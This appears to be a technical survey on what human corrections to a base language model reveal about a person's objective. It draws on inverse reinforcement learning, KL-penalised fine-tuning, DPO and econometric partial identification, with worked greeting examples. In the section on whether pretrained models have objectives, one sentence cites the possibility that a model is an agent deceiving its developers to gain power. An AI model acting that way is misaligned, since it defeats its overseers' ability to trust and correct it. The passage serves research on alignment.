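# Partial identification of human preferences learned as corrections to a base model

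## Corrections, objectives and what it means to identify something

People often teach an AI system by correcting a model that already does the job tolerably. They edit its text, take over from it, stop it, or pick a different output. Developers use these corrections to try to infer the person's objective, meaning what they want in general, so that the next version needs less correcting. Identification, a term from econometrics, refers to what developers could learn about that objective from an unlimited number of corrections. Often, even unlimited corrections and reasonable assumptions would only narrow the objective to a range of possibilities. Econometricians call this partial identification.

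Email drafting is a simple example. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMail*, watched eight people write awkward emails with AI tools. One participant said that the drafts always opened with "I hope this message finds you well", and that they replaced the line every time with a greeting of their own. The edit shows that the person preferred the new greeting for that email, but not why. They may dislike all stock phrases, dislike only this one, or find it too stiff for a friend but right for a bank. Each of these preferences would produce the same edit, but they call for different drafts next time.

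In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) conjecture that a hidden preference drives such edits and that it changes with the setting, for example from informal writing for a relative to formal writing for a colleague. They concede that users don't state the preference directly in an edit, and that an edit can be interpreted in several ways. In their experiments, the language model GPT-4 simulated the user, with preferences that the researchers wrote for each type of document. They could therefore check an inferred preference against a known correct answer, which is not available for a real person.

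The text that a person leaves unchanged is also hard to interpret. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit model-written drafts of wedding vows, apology letters and similar pieces, and compared the results with pieces that the same people wrote unaided. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but on an automatic measure of style the edited texts stayed closer to the model's writing than to the person's. Participants nevertheless found them just as representative of themselves. The finished text is therefore a mixture of what the person wanted and what the model supplied. We can't tell from the text alone whether the person approved of the model's share, failed to notice it or thought it not worth the trouble of changing.

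### Policies, rewards and choice rules

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output for each input. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write it as π(y|x), where x is the prompt and y is the reply. A reward function r(x, y) scores each output, with higher scores for better outputs. It describes what someone wants, or what a pattern of behaviour would be good for, and need not exist inside a model.

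Language models get their first policy from pretraining, in which developers train a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a large body of text. Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion such pieces. Developers specify no objective beyond prediction, such as one about greetings or readers. They then fine-tune the model from human feedback, first training it to imitate good answers. Next, they ask people which of two answers is better, fit a reward function to their choices, and train the policy to score well on it.

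The base model, with policy π0, is the model whose behaviour people correct. It may come straight from pretraining or may already have been fine-tuned several times. A correction is any human act that changes or rejects the base model's output.

Developers rarely let training pursue the fitted reward without restraint, because the fit is poor for outputs unlike those that people judged. They subtract a penalty for moving away from π0. The penalty is a strength β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π0) over the outputs of the new policy. The policy that does best under this penalty has a simple form:

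π(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the base model uses a stock greeting 90% of the time and a personal one 10% of the time, and the personal greeting gets 2 points more reward. With this same reward, the new policy uses the personal greeting about 45% of the time if β = 1 and about 23% if β = 2. An observer who saw only the new policy could not tell how much of it came from the reward and how much from the base model.

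If π0 gives every option the same weight, the formula turns into the softmax choice rule:

π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)/τ), with the sum taken over all options y′

Here τ is the temperature. When τ is low, the policy almost always chooses the best option, and when it is high, the choice is close to random. A policy of this form is called soft-optimal for r because it favours better options but doesn't choose the best every time.

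The Bradley–Terry model of comparisons is the same rule for two options. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, it gives each item a hidden strength, and an item's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. With strengths written as exponentials of reward, and leaving out the prompt, this becomes:

P(y preferred to y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)))

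Two outputs with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 point gives an output a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points gives it an 88% chance. Developers use the formula in reverse to find the reward gap that would explain how often people prefer one output to the other.

This approach can recover only the gap between the rewards of replies to the same prompt, because adding 100 to the reward of every reply changes no probability in any of the three formulas. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the example of an owner who keeps or replaces an engine. At low mileage, the true rewards are 1.0 for keeping and −0.5 for replacing. Working back from the fine-tuned policy gives 0.24 and −1.26, which preserves the gap of 1.5 but not the rewards themselves. More generally, Zeng and colleagues note that no unique reward function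 fits preference data best unless the reward of some reference option is fixed in advance.

Edits fit this scheme imperfectly. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) describe the base model as sampling a draft y and the person as returning a text y′, which is identical to y if they change nothing. It is safer to treat the edit as a comparison in which the person preferred y′ to y than to treat y′ as an ideal answer, because the person may have stopped after improving the draft only partly. To derive the Bradley–Terry formula from such comparisons, Misra and colleagues assume that people edit y into y′ more readily than the reverse, in exact proportion to how much more likely y′ is than y under the best policy. The logged edits do not establish that people edit this way.

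### What unlimited data would settle

A researcher may be unable to learn a quantity because the sample is too small or because that kind of data could never reveal it. *Partial Identification in Econometrics* (Tamer, 2010) describes identification analysis as asking what one could learn from an infinitely large sample. Whatever would still be unknown is not due to sample size.

In the simplest example, someone observes that a + b = 10 and wants to know b. Their only other information is that a lies between 0 and 4, so b lies between 6 and 10. Now suppose each reading of the sum has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 readings the average is accurate to about ±0.2, so b lies between roughly 5.8 and 10.2. After 10,000 readings the limits are 5.98 and 10.02. The extra width at each end is sampling error, which shrinks towards zero with more readings. The remaining range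 from 6 to 10 is an identification problem, which observing a would resolve but further readings of the sum would not.

The standard terms are easy to state for this case:

- A quantity is point-identified if only one value of it fits the assumptions and unlimited data. The sum is point-identified here; a and b are not.
- The identified set contains all the values that fit. For b it is the interval [6, 10].
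- Bounds are sharp if they are the narrowest that the data and assumptions justify. The bounds 6 and 10 are sharp, because every value between them goes with some permitted a (b = 7 goes with a = 3).

The interval [5, 12] must also contain b, but it includes values that the available information rules out. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls such a set an outer region and notes that outer regions are often easier to compute and sometimes good enough. If a decision depends only on whether b is positive, [5, 12] is as useful as [6, 10].

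The same distinction arises in the development of language models. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical team that scores replies with an automated judge biased towards long answers and has no unbiased human ratings for comparison. Scoring more replies gives the team a more precise estimate of the biased score but leaves it just as uncertain about what users think of the replies. A company with a million logged edits may be in a similar position, and the usual error bars would not show it, because they measure only the uncertainty that more edits would reduce.

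### Bounds and the price of assumptions

Economists studied partial identification before it had that name. In 1934 Ragnar Frisch examined how to estimate the slope of a line when both variables are measured with error. He showed that the true slope must lie between two numbers computable from the data, and that the data give no reason to prefer any value in between over another. Tamer treats Frisch's "possibility set" as what would now be called an identified set with sharp bounds. In 1949 Tjalling Koopmans formally distinguished identification from sampling error. For decades afterwards, as Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, most researchers treated a parameter as either identified or not, and added assumptions until it was identified.

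Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, began to change this in 1989 with bounds for surveys in which some answers are missing. That work grew into a systematic research programme in the 1990s. Tamer's 2010 review and Molinari's 2020 review are standard guides to it. In the procedure Molinari describes, the analyst first finds the set of values compatible with the data alone, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how much each shrinks the set. This may leave a single value, but that is not the goal.

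Manski calls the trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility": the more a researcher assumes, the less reason others have to believe the conclusion. In the example of the sum, assuming that a is at least 3 narrows the interval for b from [6, 10] to [6, 7]. But if a is 1, then b is 9, which lies outside the narrower interval, and further readings of the sum would not reveal the mistake.

The softmax rule is a strong assumption of this sort. Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with a textbook example in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*. A traveller takes the car half the time and a blue bus half the time. The operator then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. We would expect the two buses to share the old bus trips, but the softmax rule gives each of the three options a third, so bus travel rises from a half to two thirds. Scheid and colleagues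 instead let preferences vary freely across people and compute the lowest and highest choice probabilities that the observed choices allow for a new menu. This gives an interval, where the softmax rule would give a single number. The same trade-off between weaker assumptions and a more precise prediction arises when we use comparisons between some outputs to predict a person's choice among others.

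The statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose an early version of these intervals for surveys, later played it down because the worst-case errors were too large to be useful. Manski reports that many researchers still think only single values are worth having. He replies that a wide interval accurately reflects what the data and the credible assumptions support. In his *Acceptance speech* (2026) for a BBVA Foundation award, he argued that false precision is itself harmful because it hides the value of further research and of decision rules made for uncertainty. That seems right for corrections too, but an interval that excludes nothing doesn't help anyone choose what to build. How useful the method is depends on how narrow the sets are under assumptions that people can defend.

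### The problem in symbols

Let U be the intended objective, the function that ranks outcomes as the person wants them ranked. Let r0 be the base objective, a reward function for which the base model's behaviour would be optimal. The problem is then to learn about U when

U = ω·r0 + d

ω is the weight of the base objective r0 in the intended objective U. The correction term d, also called the residual reward, is what must be added to the weighted base objective to get U. Researchers can observe the corrections, and they can observe π0 by running the model and recording its probabilities, but they cannot observe r0, and many reward functions would fit the same π0.

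The equation defines d as U − ω·r0, so it holds for any U, r0 and ω, whatever people or models are like. It does not imply that the base model has goals, since r0 only describes behaviour. The additive form suits fine-tuning because, in the KL formula above, the logarithm of the new policy is the logarithm of the old one plus r/β, minus a constant.

Which quantities remain uncertain depends on what the corrections measure. Suppose, generously, that a very long record of comparisons determined U completely, apart from its level. The right-hand side would then have a known total and two unknown parts, like a + b = 10, so d would be as uncertain as ω·r0. If the record instead determined only d, the change that the person asked for, U would be as uncertain as ω·r0. In the email case, d would cover the greeting, and ω·r0 would cover everything that the person never touched, such as the draft's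 politeness, its length and how frankly it admits a mistake. Firm conclusions about those features require a defensible limit on ω·r0, like knowing that a lies between 0 and 4.

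## What behaviour reveals about the objective behind it

The base model's behaviour is the obvious place to look for a limit on ω·r0, since researchers can record π0 as fully as they like. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. It is usually applied to skilled people, such as drivers and pilots, but the mathematics works for any policy. It requires an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, and the most convenient one is that the policy is soft-optimal. A pretrained model may not be soft-optimal, but the assumption shows how much researchers could learn from behaviour in a favourable case.

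### One choice at a time

In a one-step problem, the model gives a reply and nothing follows. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule, with α for the temperature, and rearranging gives:

r(x, y) = α·log π(y|x) + c(x)

Here c(x) comes from the rule's denominator and is the same for every reply to the prompt. Anyone who knew the policy exactly would therefore know the reward up to a scale α and one constant for each prompt.

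Suppose the base model opens 90% of its emails with a stock greeting and 10% with a personal one. The logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is about 2.2, so the stock greeting leads by 2.2 points if α = 1 and by 4.4 points if α = 2. Seeing more emails would not help determine which α is right. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) notes that the scale of the reward cannot be separated from the temperature using behaviour, and sets the temperature to 1 by convention. The order of the replies and the ratios between the gaps are the same for every α.

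The inferred gaps depend on the softmax rule as much as on the data. Suppose the model instead used its best greeting 80% of the time and tossed a fair coin between the two greetings the other 20%. It would still use them 90% and 10% of the time, but the stock greeting could lead by a tenth of a point or by a thousand points. We can infer the size of a gap from randomness in behaviour only if the amount of randomness depends on that size.

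A deterministic optimal policy, which always takes the best option, reveals far less. If the model used the stock greeting every time, we would learn only that no other greeting had a higher reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that this rules out very little. A reward that is the same for every action fits any behaviour, because every action is then optimal. So does a reward that gives the chosen action any positive number and the others zero. If the softmax assumption holds, we can calculate all the reward gaps from a language model's probabilities. We can learn little about them from text sampled at a temperature of zero, because the model then outputs only the most probable token (a word or piece of a word) at each step.

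### Choices with consequences

Most tasks take several steps. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state and moves to another state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by a discount γ, which is between 0 and 1. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Because the policy depends only on this total, we cannot tell from behaviour whether an action is attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads.

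Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a family of reward changes now known as potential shaping. Each change assigns an arbitrary number Φ to every state, with zero for the end of the episode, and adds γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. After discounting, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so the best course of action stays the same.

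For example, let γ be 0.5. In state s, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to state t, where the only action gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. Action b gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode immediately. The value of a is 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, and the value of b is 2. If t has a potential of 4 and s has a potential of 0, shaping raises the reward for a to 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, leaves the reward for b at 2, and lowers the reward in t to 3 − 4 = −1. Both values stay the same, since a now has a value of 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2.5. At a temperature of 1, a soft-optimal agent chooses a 62% of the time under both sets of rewards, so an observer could not distinguish the two sets from any record of its choices.

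The two sets of rewards predict different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose a now ends the episode at once and both sets of rewards stay the same. Under the original rewards, a is worth 1 and b is worth 2, so the agent should choose a 27% of the time. Under the shaped rewards, a is worth 3, so the agent should choose it 73% of the time.

Cao and colleagues worked out every reward that fits a given soft-optimal policy. Let v(s) be the value of being in state s. A soft-optimal policy satisfies α·log π(a|s) = (value of a in s) − v(s), and the value of a is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′. Rearranging gives:

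r(s, a) = α·log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

E stands for the average over the possible next states. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any function v, exactly one reward makes the policy soft-optimal and has v as its value. Here v acts as the potential with its sign reversed. Counting the unknowns in the example gives the same answer. There are three rewards, but the policy has only one independent number, the probability of a in s, so two numbers remain free, one for each state.

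Economists had reached this result earlier through dynamic discrete choice models, which describe repeated decisions such as when to replace an engine. In these models, people always take the option that is best for them at the time, but part of each option's payoff is a private shock that the researcher cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the same rewards lead to the same choice probabilities as in the soft-optimal model. Behaviour therefore can't show whether an agent randomises or has varying reasons that nobody recorded. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, derived exactly what such choices leave undetermined about the payoffs. In Kang's restatement, two reward functions produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping.

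Economists usually address this by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In the engine case, the analyst takes the cost of a new engine from outside the data. Kang shows that the policy then determines all the other rewards, and calls the step a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. But the choice of fixed rewards affects predictions about a changed environment. If we set the reward for b and the reward in t to zero in the example, the reward for a is 0.5. These rewards fit the observed behaviour perfectly but wrongly predict that an agent with the original rewards would still favour a when a ends the episode at once.

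Setting v to zero and α to 1 gives another simple solution, in which the reward is log π. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that using this reward in place of the true one gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the discount and the transitions between states stay the same. Under all four sets of rewards below, a is better than b by the same amount in the original environment.

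| Rewards | a in s | b in s | Action in t | Lead of a over b | Lead if a ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Shaped | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Anchored at zero | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| log π | −0.47 | −0.97 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Changing the discount has a similar effect. If we evaluate the same actions with γ = 0.8, a leads by 1.4 points under the original rewards, by 0.2 under the shaped rewards and by 0.5 under log π. So log π can safely replace the unknown reward for comparing policies in the setting where we observed the behaviour, but it is unreliable elsewhere.

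### Comparing sources of data

Demonstrations are only one source of evidence about a reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) compare sources by which reward functions each cannot distinguish. They treat a source as a function that takes a reward function and returns everything an unlimited record would contain. If two reward functions produce the same record, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. Source X is no more ambiguous than source Y if any two reward functions that X cannot distinguish are also indistinguishable under Y. The same test compares uses of a reward by their ambiguity tolerance, which is how much uncertainty about the reward each use can bear.

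The table gives their results for demonstrations and for comparisons between trajectories. A trajectory is a complete run of states and actions from a starting state, such as writing a whole email. In a noisy comparison, a person's chance of choosing the better run follows the Bradley–Terry formula with a known temperature. The last column applies each result to the example.

| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined | Separates the original and shaped rewards? |
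|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any fragments of behaviour | Rewards for transitions that cannot happen | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards for transitions out of reach | No |
| Soft-optimal demonstrations | All potential shaping; how a reward divides among possible next states; rewards for transitions out of reach | No |
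| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same best actions in the states visited | No |

Each source in the table is at least as informative as the one below it. Complete trajectories don't separate the two sets of rewards, because the run through a totals 2.5 and the run through b totals 2 under both. Fragments do, because a person can compare step a alone with step b alone. Someone with the original rewards would choose a 27% of the time, and someone with the shaped rewards 73%. Such a comparison requires people to judge a step without regard to what it leads to, which may be difficult when the step is, say, the first half of an email.

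Noiseless comparisons do not fit into this single ranking. If a person always picks the better of two trajectories, we learn their order but not the distance between them. Knowing that the person prefers A to B and B to C, for example, doesn't tell us whether they would take B over an even chance of A or C, so the order may not determine the best policy in an environment with chance events. Skalse and colleagues therefore find noisy comparisons more informative than noiseless ones, although they stress that this depends on the precise form of the noise.

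For replies to a single prompt, comparisons and soft-optimal demonstrations reveal mostly the same information about reward. If a person's choices between replies and the replies they write both follow the softmax rule with a known temperature, unlimited data of either kind would reveal the reward gap between each pair of replies. In practice the two can differ, because people can often recognise a good reply that they would never have written.

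When actions have uncertain results, it matters how a reward is divided among the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Rewards of 0 and 4 for the two states average 2, as do rewards of 2 and 2, so both fit the same demonstrations. If the odds change to nine to one in favour of the first state, the averages become 0.4 and 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that where the transitions differ between training and use, a reward that fits the training data perfectly can have any average under the new transitions. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) observe in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that in plain text generation the next state is just the existing text with the new token added, so this problem does not arise. It does arise when a model calls outside tools or waits for someone's answer.

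These classifications assume that people behave as the choice model describes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or soft-optimal. The same kind of assumption is even more doubtful for a base model, because it is unclear whether the model optimises anything.

### Does a pretrained model have an objective?

Wulfmeier and colleagues treat writing as a sequence of decisions in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Combining this with the formula from Cao and colleagues gives a candidate for the base objective. Assume that the model is soft-optimal, that there is no discount within a reply, and that a finished reply has no further value. When we add up the rewards of all the tokens, each intermediate v appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. What remains for the whole reply is:

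r0(x, y) = α·log π0(y|x) + c(x)

So for complete replies the sequential problem reduces to the one-step problem, and log π0 fixes the base objective up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. The rewards of individual tokens are identified only up to potential shaping. This matters if a person stops an email after its first sentence, because the opening may have a high probability because of what usually follows it, just as a's value came from t.

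The formula would produce a base objective for anything that behaves at random, so the existence of a fitting r0 is no evidence that a model has an objective. Cao and colleagues' theorem covers every policy that gives each action a positive probability, and a language model's output layer gives every token a positive probability. A loaded die that lands on six half the time, and on each other face a tenth of the time, is soft-optimal for a reward that puts six 1.6 points ahead, but the die has no objective. A better test is whether the same reward still fits when the environment changes, and Cao and colleagues show that there may be no single reward that does.

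Pretraining can be viewed as imitation that encodes a reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues show that the standard training objective, making the training text as probable as possible, is a special case of one method of inverse reinforcement learning. The general method adds a term that ties each token's probability to the value of the text that follows, and setting that term's weight to zero gives ordinary next-token training. When they fine-tuned models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters on tasks such as summarising and school mathematics, the general method performed at least as well as ordinary training and produced more varied outputs. They also extracted reward functions from the demonstrations and found signs that these could help in later training. This supports the view that human-written text carries usable information about what makes text good, though it doesn't show that the trained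 network pursues the extracted reward.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that fitting a policy by maximum likelihood is equivalent to inverse reinforcement learning in which the candidate rewards are multiples of the policy's log-probabilities. The proof does not assume that the expert who supplied the data was optimising any reward, so the equivalence would hold even if the training text came from people with no consistent aim.

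If log π0 does encode a reward, it is also unclear whose. Suppose that half of all writers always sign off with "Kind regards" and the other half always with "Cheers". A perfect imitator uses each half the time, so the formula gives both the same reward. That reward describes someone who is indifferent between the two, although every writer in the data strongly prefers one. Pretraining text comes from millions of people with different purposes, so the reward we recover from it need not match the objective of any of them.

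The other view is that a pretrained model is a probability distribution over text and has no goal concerning the text's effects. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that we do not know what a language model does internally, and say it could be anything from a loose collection of heuristics to an agent that deceives its developers to gain power. They argue that the most useful description is a predictive model of the world, which infers what situation would have produced a prompt and then predicts the text that would come next. Such a model is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and doesn't choose early words to make later ones easier to predict.

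Interpreting log π0 as a base objective would then be a mistake. A weather forecaster's goal, if she has one, is to forecast accurately, so putting the chance of rain at 90% doesn't mean she wants rain. She would say 10% just as readily if the evidence pointed that way. Likewise, a predictor assigns high probability to "I hope this message finds you well" because people often write it in the kind of email being predicted. A prompt that suggested a different writer would change the probability but not the model's purpose.

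*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a variant of pretraining in which the model reasons before it predicts each token and gets a positive reward if the prediction matches the real text, and zero otherwise. Unlike in ordinary pretraining, developers specify a reward, but it depends only on the match with existing text. It can also distort the model's probabilities. Suppose that "Best" precedes "regards" in 60% of sign-offs and "wishes" in 40%. Ordinary pretraining pushes the model towards those frequencies. Under a reward for matches, always predicting "regards" succeeds 60% of the time, while predicting each word as often as it occurs succeeds only 52%. A model that maximised this reward would never predict "wishes", and its log-probabilities would greatly overstate how strongly writers favour "regards".

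Most people correct models that developers have already fine-tuned, and the predictive view is less secure for these models. Hubinger and colleagues are themselves unsure whether it suits models trained on human feedback. Fine-tuning does put an explicit reward into π0, but the formula mixes that reward with the pretrained model's probabilities. In the earlier greeting example, a reward that favoured the personal greeting by 2 points, with β = 1, raised its share from 10% to 45%. Applying the formula to the fine-tuned model, with α = 1, still puts the personal greeting 0.2 points behind the stock greeting, because the stock greeting had a 2.2-point lead in the pretrained model. Whether we call the stock greeting part of this model's objective depends on whether we think the pretrained probabilities expressed an objective.

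Which of these views is right affects what we can learn from U = ω·r0 + d. If imitation encodes what writers value, r0 reflects those values, and the base model's habits are some evidence of what the person wants where they made no correction. We still don't know the scale α, so we don't know how heavily to weight log π0. If the model is only a predictor, we can still write the equation with log π0 in place of r0, but that term measures how common a text is, which need not reflect what anyone wants. We would then need separate evidence that the person tends to approve of common text before giving the term any weight in their objective.

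## Why the base objective and the correction cannot be told apart

Suppose researchers know the base policy π0 and the corrected policy π1 exactly. The corrected policy gives the probability of each reply after correction, either in the texts the person finally accepts or in a model trained on the corrections. Even then, researchers could not work out how much of π1 comes from the base objective and how much from the correction.

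### The separation argument

The argument is a derivation from standard facts about soft-optimal policies, not a published theorem. It has three premises:

1. The base policy is soft-optimal for the base objective, so r0 = α0·log π0 + c0(x), where α0 is its temperature.
2. The corrected policy is soft-optimal for the intended objective, so U = α·log π1 + c1(x).
3. The intended objective is U = ω·r0 + d, which is true by the definition of d.

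Putting the first two equations into the third and rearranging gives:

d = α·log π1 − λ·log π0 + c(x)

Here λ is the base weight, equal to ω·α0, and c(x) collects the constants. For any value of λ, the formula gives a correction term d that fits. Adding λ·log π0 to d always gives α·log π1, and so the same corrected policy.

Collecting more prompts doesn't help us learn λ, because each one adds new values of d along with new probabilities, and d can take any values that satisfy the formula. We would need a restriction on d or U from outside the record, such as the assumption that the same person would apply the same objective when correcting a second base model.

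This is the problem of a + b = 10 again, with α·log π1 as the known total. The uncertainty is still limited, because a single unknown number, λ, generates every correction term that fits. If we can defend a range for λ, we can calculate the matching range for any feature of d. (In tasks with several steps, potential shaping adds more uncertainty, but for complete replies it cancels.)

### An example with three greetings

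Suppose reply A opens an email with a stock greeting, B with a personal greeting and C with no greeting. The base model uses them with probabilities π0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which become π1 = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) after the corrections. Suppose also that α = 1 and λ lies between 0 and 1. Then d has to account for everything the person wants if λ = 0, but only for the change in log-probability if λ = 1.

For B and A, the formula gives:

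d(B) − d(A) = log(0.6/0.3) − λ·log(0.3/0.6) = 0.69 + 0.69·λ

The other gaps follow in the same way.

| Base weight λ | d(B) − d(A) | d(B) − d(C) | d(A) − d(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Identified set | [0.69, 1.39] | [0.69, 1.79] | [−0.69, 1.10] |

The personal greeting ranks above both alternatives for every permitted λ, but the corrections don't determine whether the correction term favours the stock greeting or no greeting. A leads C when λ is below about 0.61, and the order reverses above that.

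Each interval is sharp because every value in it corresponds to some permitted λ. But we can't combine the intervals freely. B's lead over A is largest at λ = 1, where its lead over C is smallest, so no λ gives a correction term with both leads at their maximum. Treating the intervals as independent would give an outer region.

The settled signs also depend on the range for λ. C might lead B if λ could exceed 1.63, and if λ could fall below −1, which would mean that the person disliked the base model's habits, A might lead B.

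### Safeguard or endorsement

The same ambiguity is built into the KL penalty that developers use in fine-tuning. Suppose they train a policy π to maximise d, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from π0. Writing out the penalty gives:

E[d] − β·KL(π‖π0) = E[d + β·log π0] + β·H(π)

E is the average over the policy's replies, and H(π) = −E[log π] is the entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its choices more evenly. On the left, the reward is d and the developers penalise distance from the base model. On the right, the reward is d + β·log π0 and they add a bonus for entropy. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policy maximises both. With β = 1 and the correction term from the last row of gaps, d = (−0.69, 0.69, 0), both procedures multiply the base model's probabilities by 0.5, 2 and 1, which gives π1.

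On one reading, the base model only guards against errors in the reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty stops the policy from collapsing to a few high-scoring answers. On this reading, the person wants d, and β·log π0 is the developers' precaution. The premise that π1 is soft-optimal for U is then false, and U = β·log(π1/π0).

On the other reading, the person endorses the habits they left uncorrected. The whole reward on the right-hand side belongs to them, so U = β·log π1.

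The difference would matter if the model had to write to someone whose name wasn't given, which would rule out a personal greeting. Under endorsement, the stock greeting scores 1.10 points higher than no greeting. Under the safeguard reading, it scores 0.69 points lower. If the person endorses only a share s of log π0, the stock greeting's advantage is −0.69 + 1.79·s, which is positive once s exceeds about 0.39. The share may differ between features, since someone can approve of a model's politeness but dislike its greetings.

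*Residual Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds on residual Q-learning, which adds a new reward to a policy whose original reward is unknown. The paper argues that the KL penalty both prevents drift and trades off the original task against an added one. In its version of the endorsement reading, fine-tuning a language model maximises the sum of an implicit reward behind human language and the reward from feedback. This holds only if the base model is soft-optimal for that implicit reward, its temperature equals β, and ω is 1.

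Wang and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated robots, for which they had written both rewards. In one test, a four-legged robot trained to run forward had to learn to move sideways as well. In theory, the ordinary KL penalty, which put a weight of 0.0001 on log π0, should have worked best. But a weight of 0.01 gave a total reward of about 5,570, against about 4,020 for the KL penalty. They attribute the gap to a base policy that was not truly soft-optimal. So even when researchers know ω, they may not be able to calculate a useful λ from it.

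Developers sometimes drop the penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several projects that got better performance with β = 0. That makes sense on the safeguard reading if the reward is reliable enough to need no protection. On the endorsement reading, these projects discarded part of the objective, but the loss would not show up on a benchmark that scored only the rewarded task. We can therefore infer little from these results about whether people value the base model's habits.

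Successful training also does not show that d is what the person wants. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward that is positive for outputs the base model produces less often than a chosen target does, and negative for outputs it produces more often. With this reward, the target is the exact optimum of KL-penalised training. We could construct such a reward for almost any target, including one that nobody wanted.

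### The base model as a prior

In a third account, the base model is a source of information. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π0 as a prior, exp(r/β) as evidence and the fine-tuned policy as the posterior. Without the KL penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring text. They argue that this would be undesirable even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because we want a language model to produce a range of texts. On this account, the penalty helps define the target policy as well as compensating for errors in the reward.

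The Bayesian account from Korbak and colleagues gives a principled reason for multiplying π0 by exp(r/β), but it doesn't let us recover the two factors from their product. The posterior (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) could come from the base model's prior combined with evidence in the ratio 0.5 : 2 : 1, or from a flat prior combined with evidence in the ratio 3 : 6 : 1. Using π0 raised to a power λ between 0 and 1 as the prior gives the cases in between. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers limited guidance on settings such as β, which determines how heavily the prior counts.

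Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, examines the special case in which the update is literally Bayesian, with one probability model covering both the replies and the signal that changes them. In this case, log(π1/π0) measures how strongly the signal favours each reply. The ratios must average 1 under the base policy, as they do for the greetings: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. Ortega shows that the usual constant for each context is undetermined even here. Most KL-penalised updates are not Bayesian in this sense.

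### What direct preference optimisation recovers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used way to train a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by rearranging the KL formula:

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

The reference policy π_ref is usually the model that developers are about to fine-tune, so here it is π0. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap between two rewards, so the term with Z(x) cancels. Developers can therefore adjust π until the gaps in β·log(π/π0), called the implicit reward, match people's choices. The implicit reward equals the correction term when λ = α = β.

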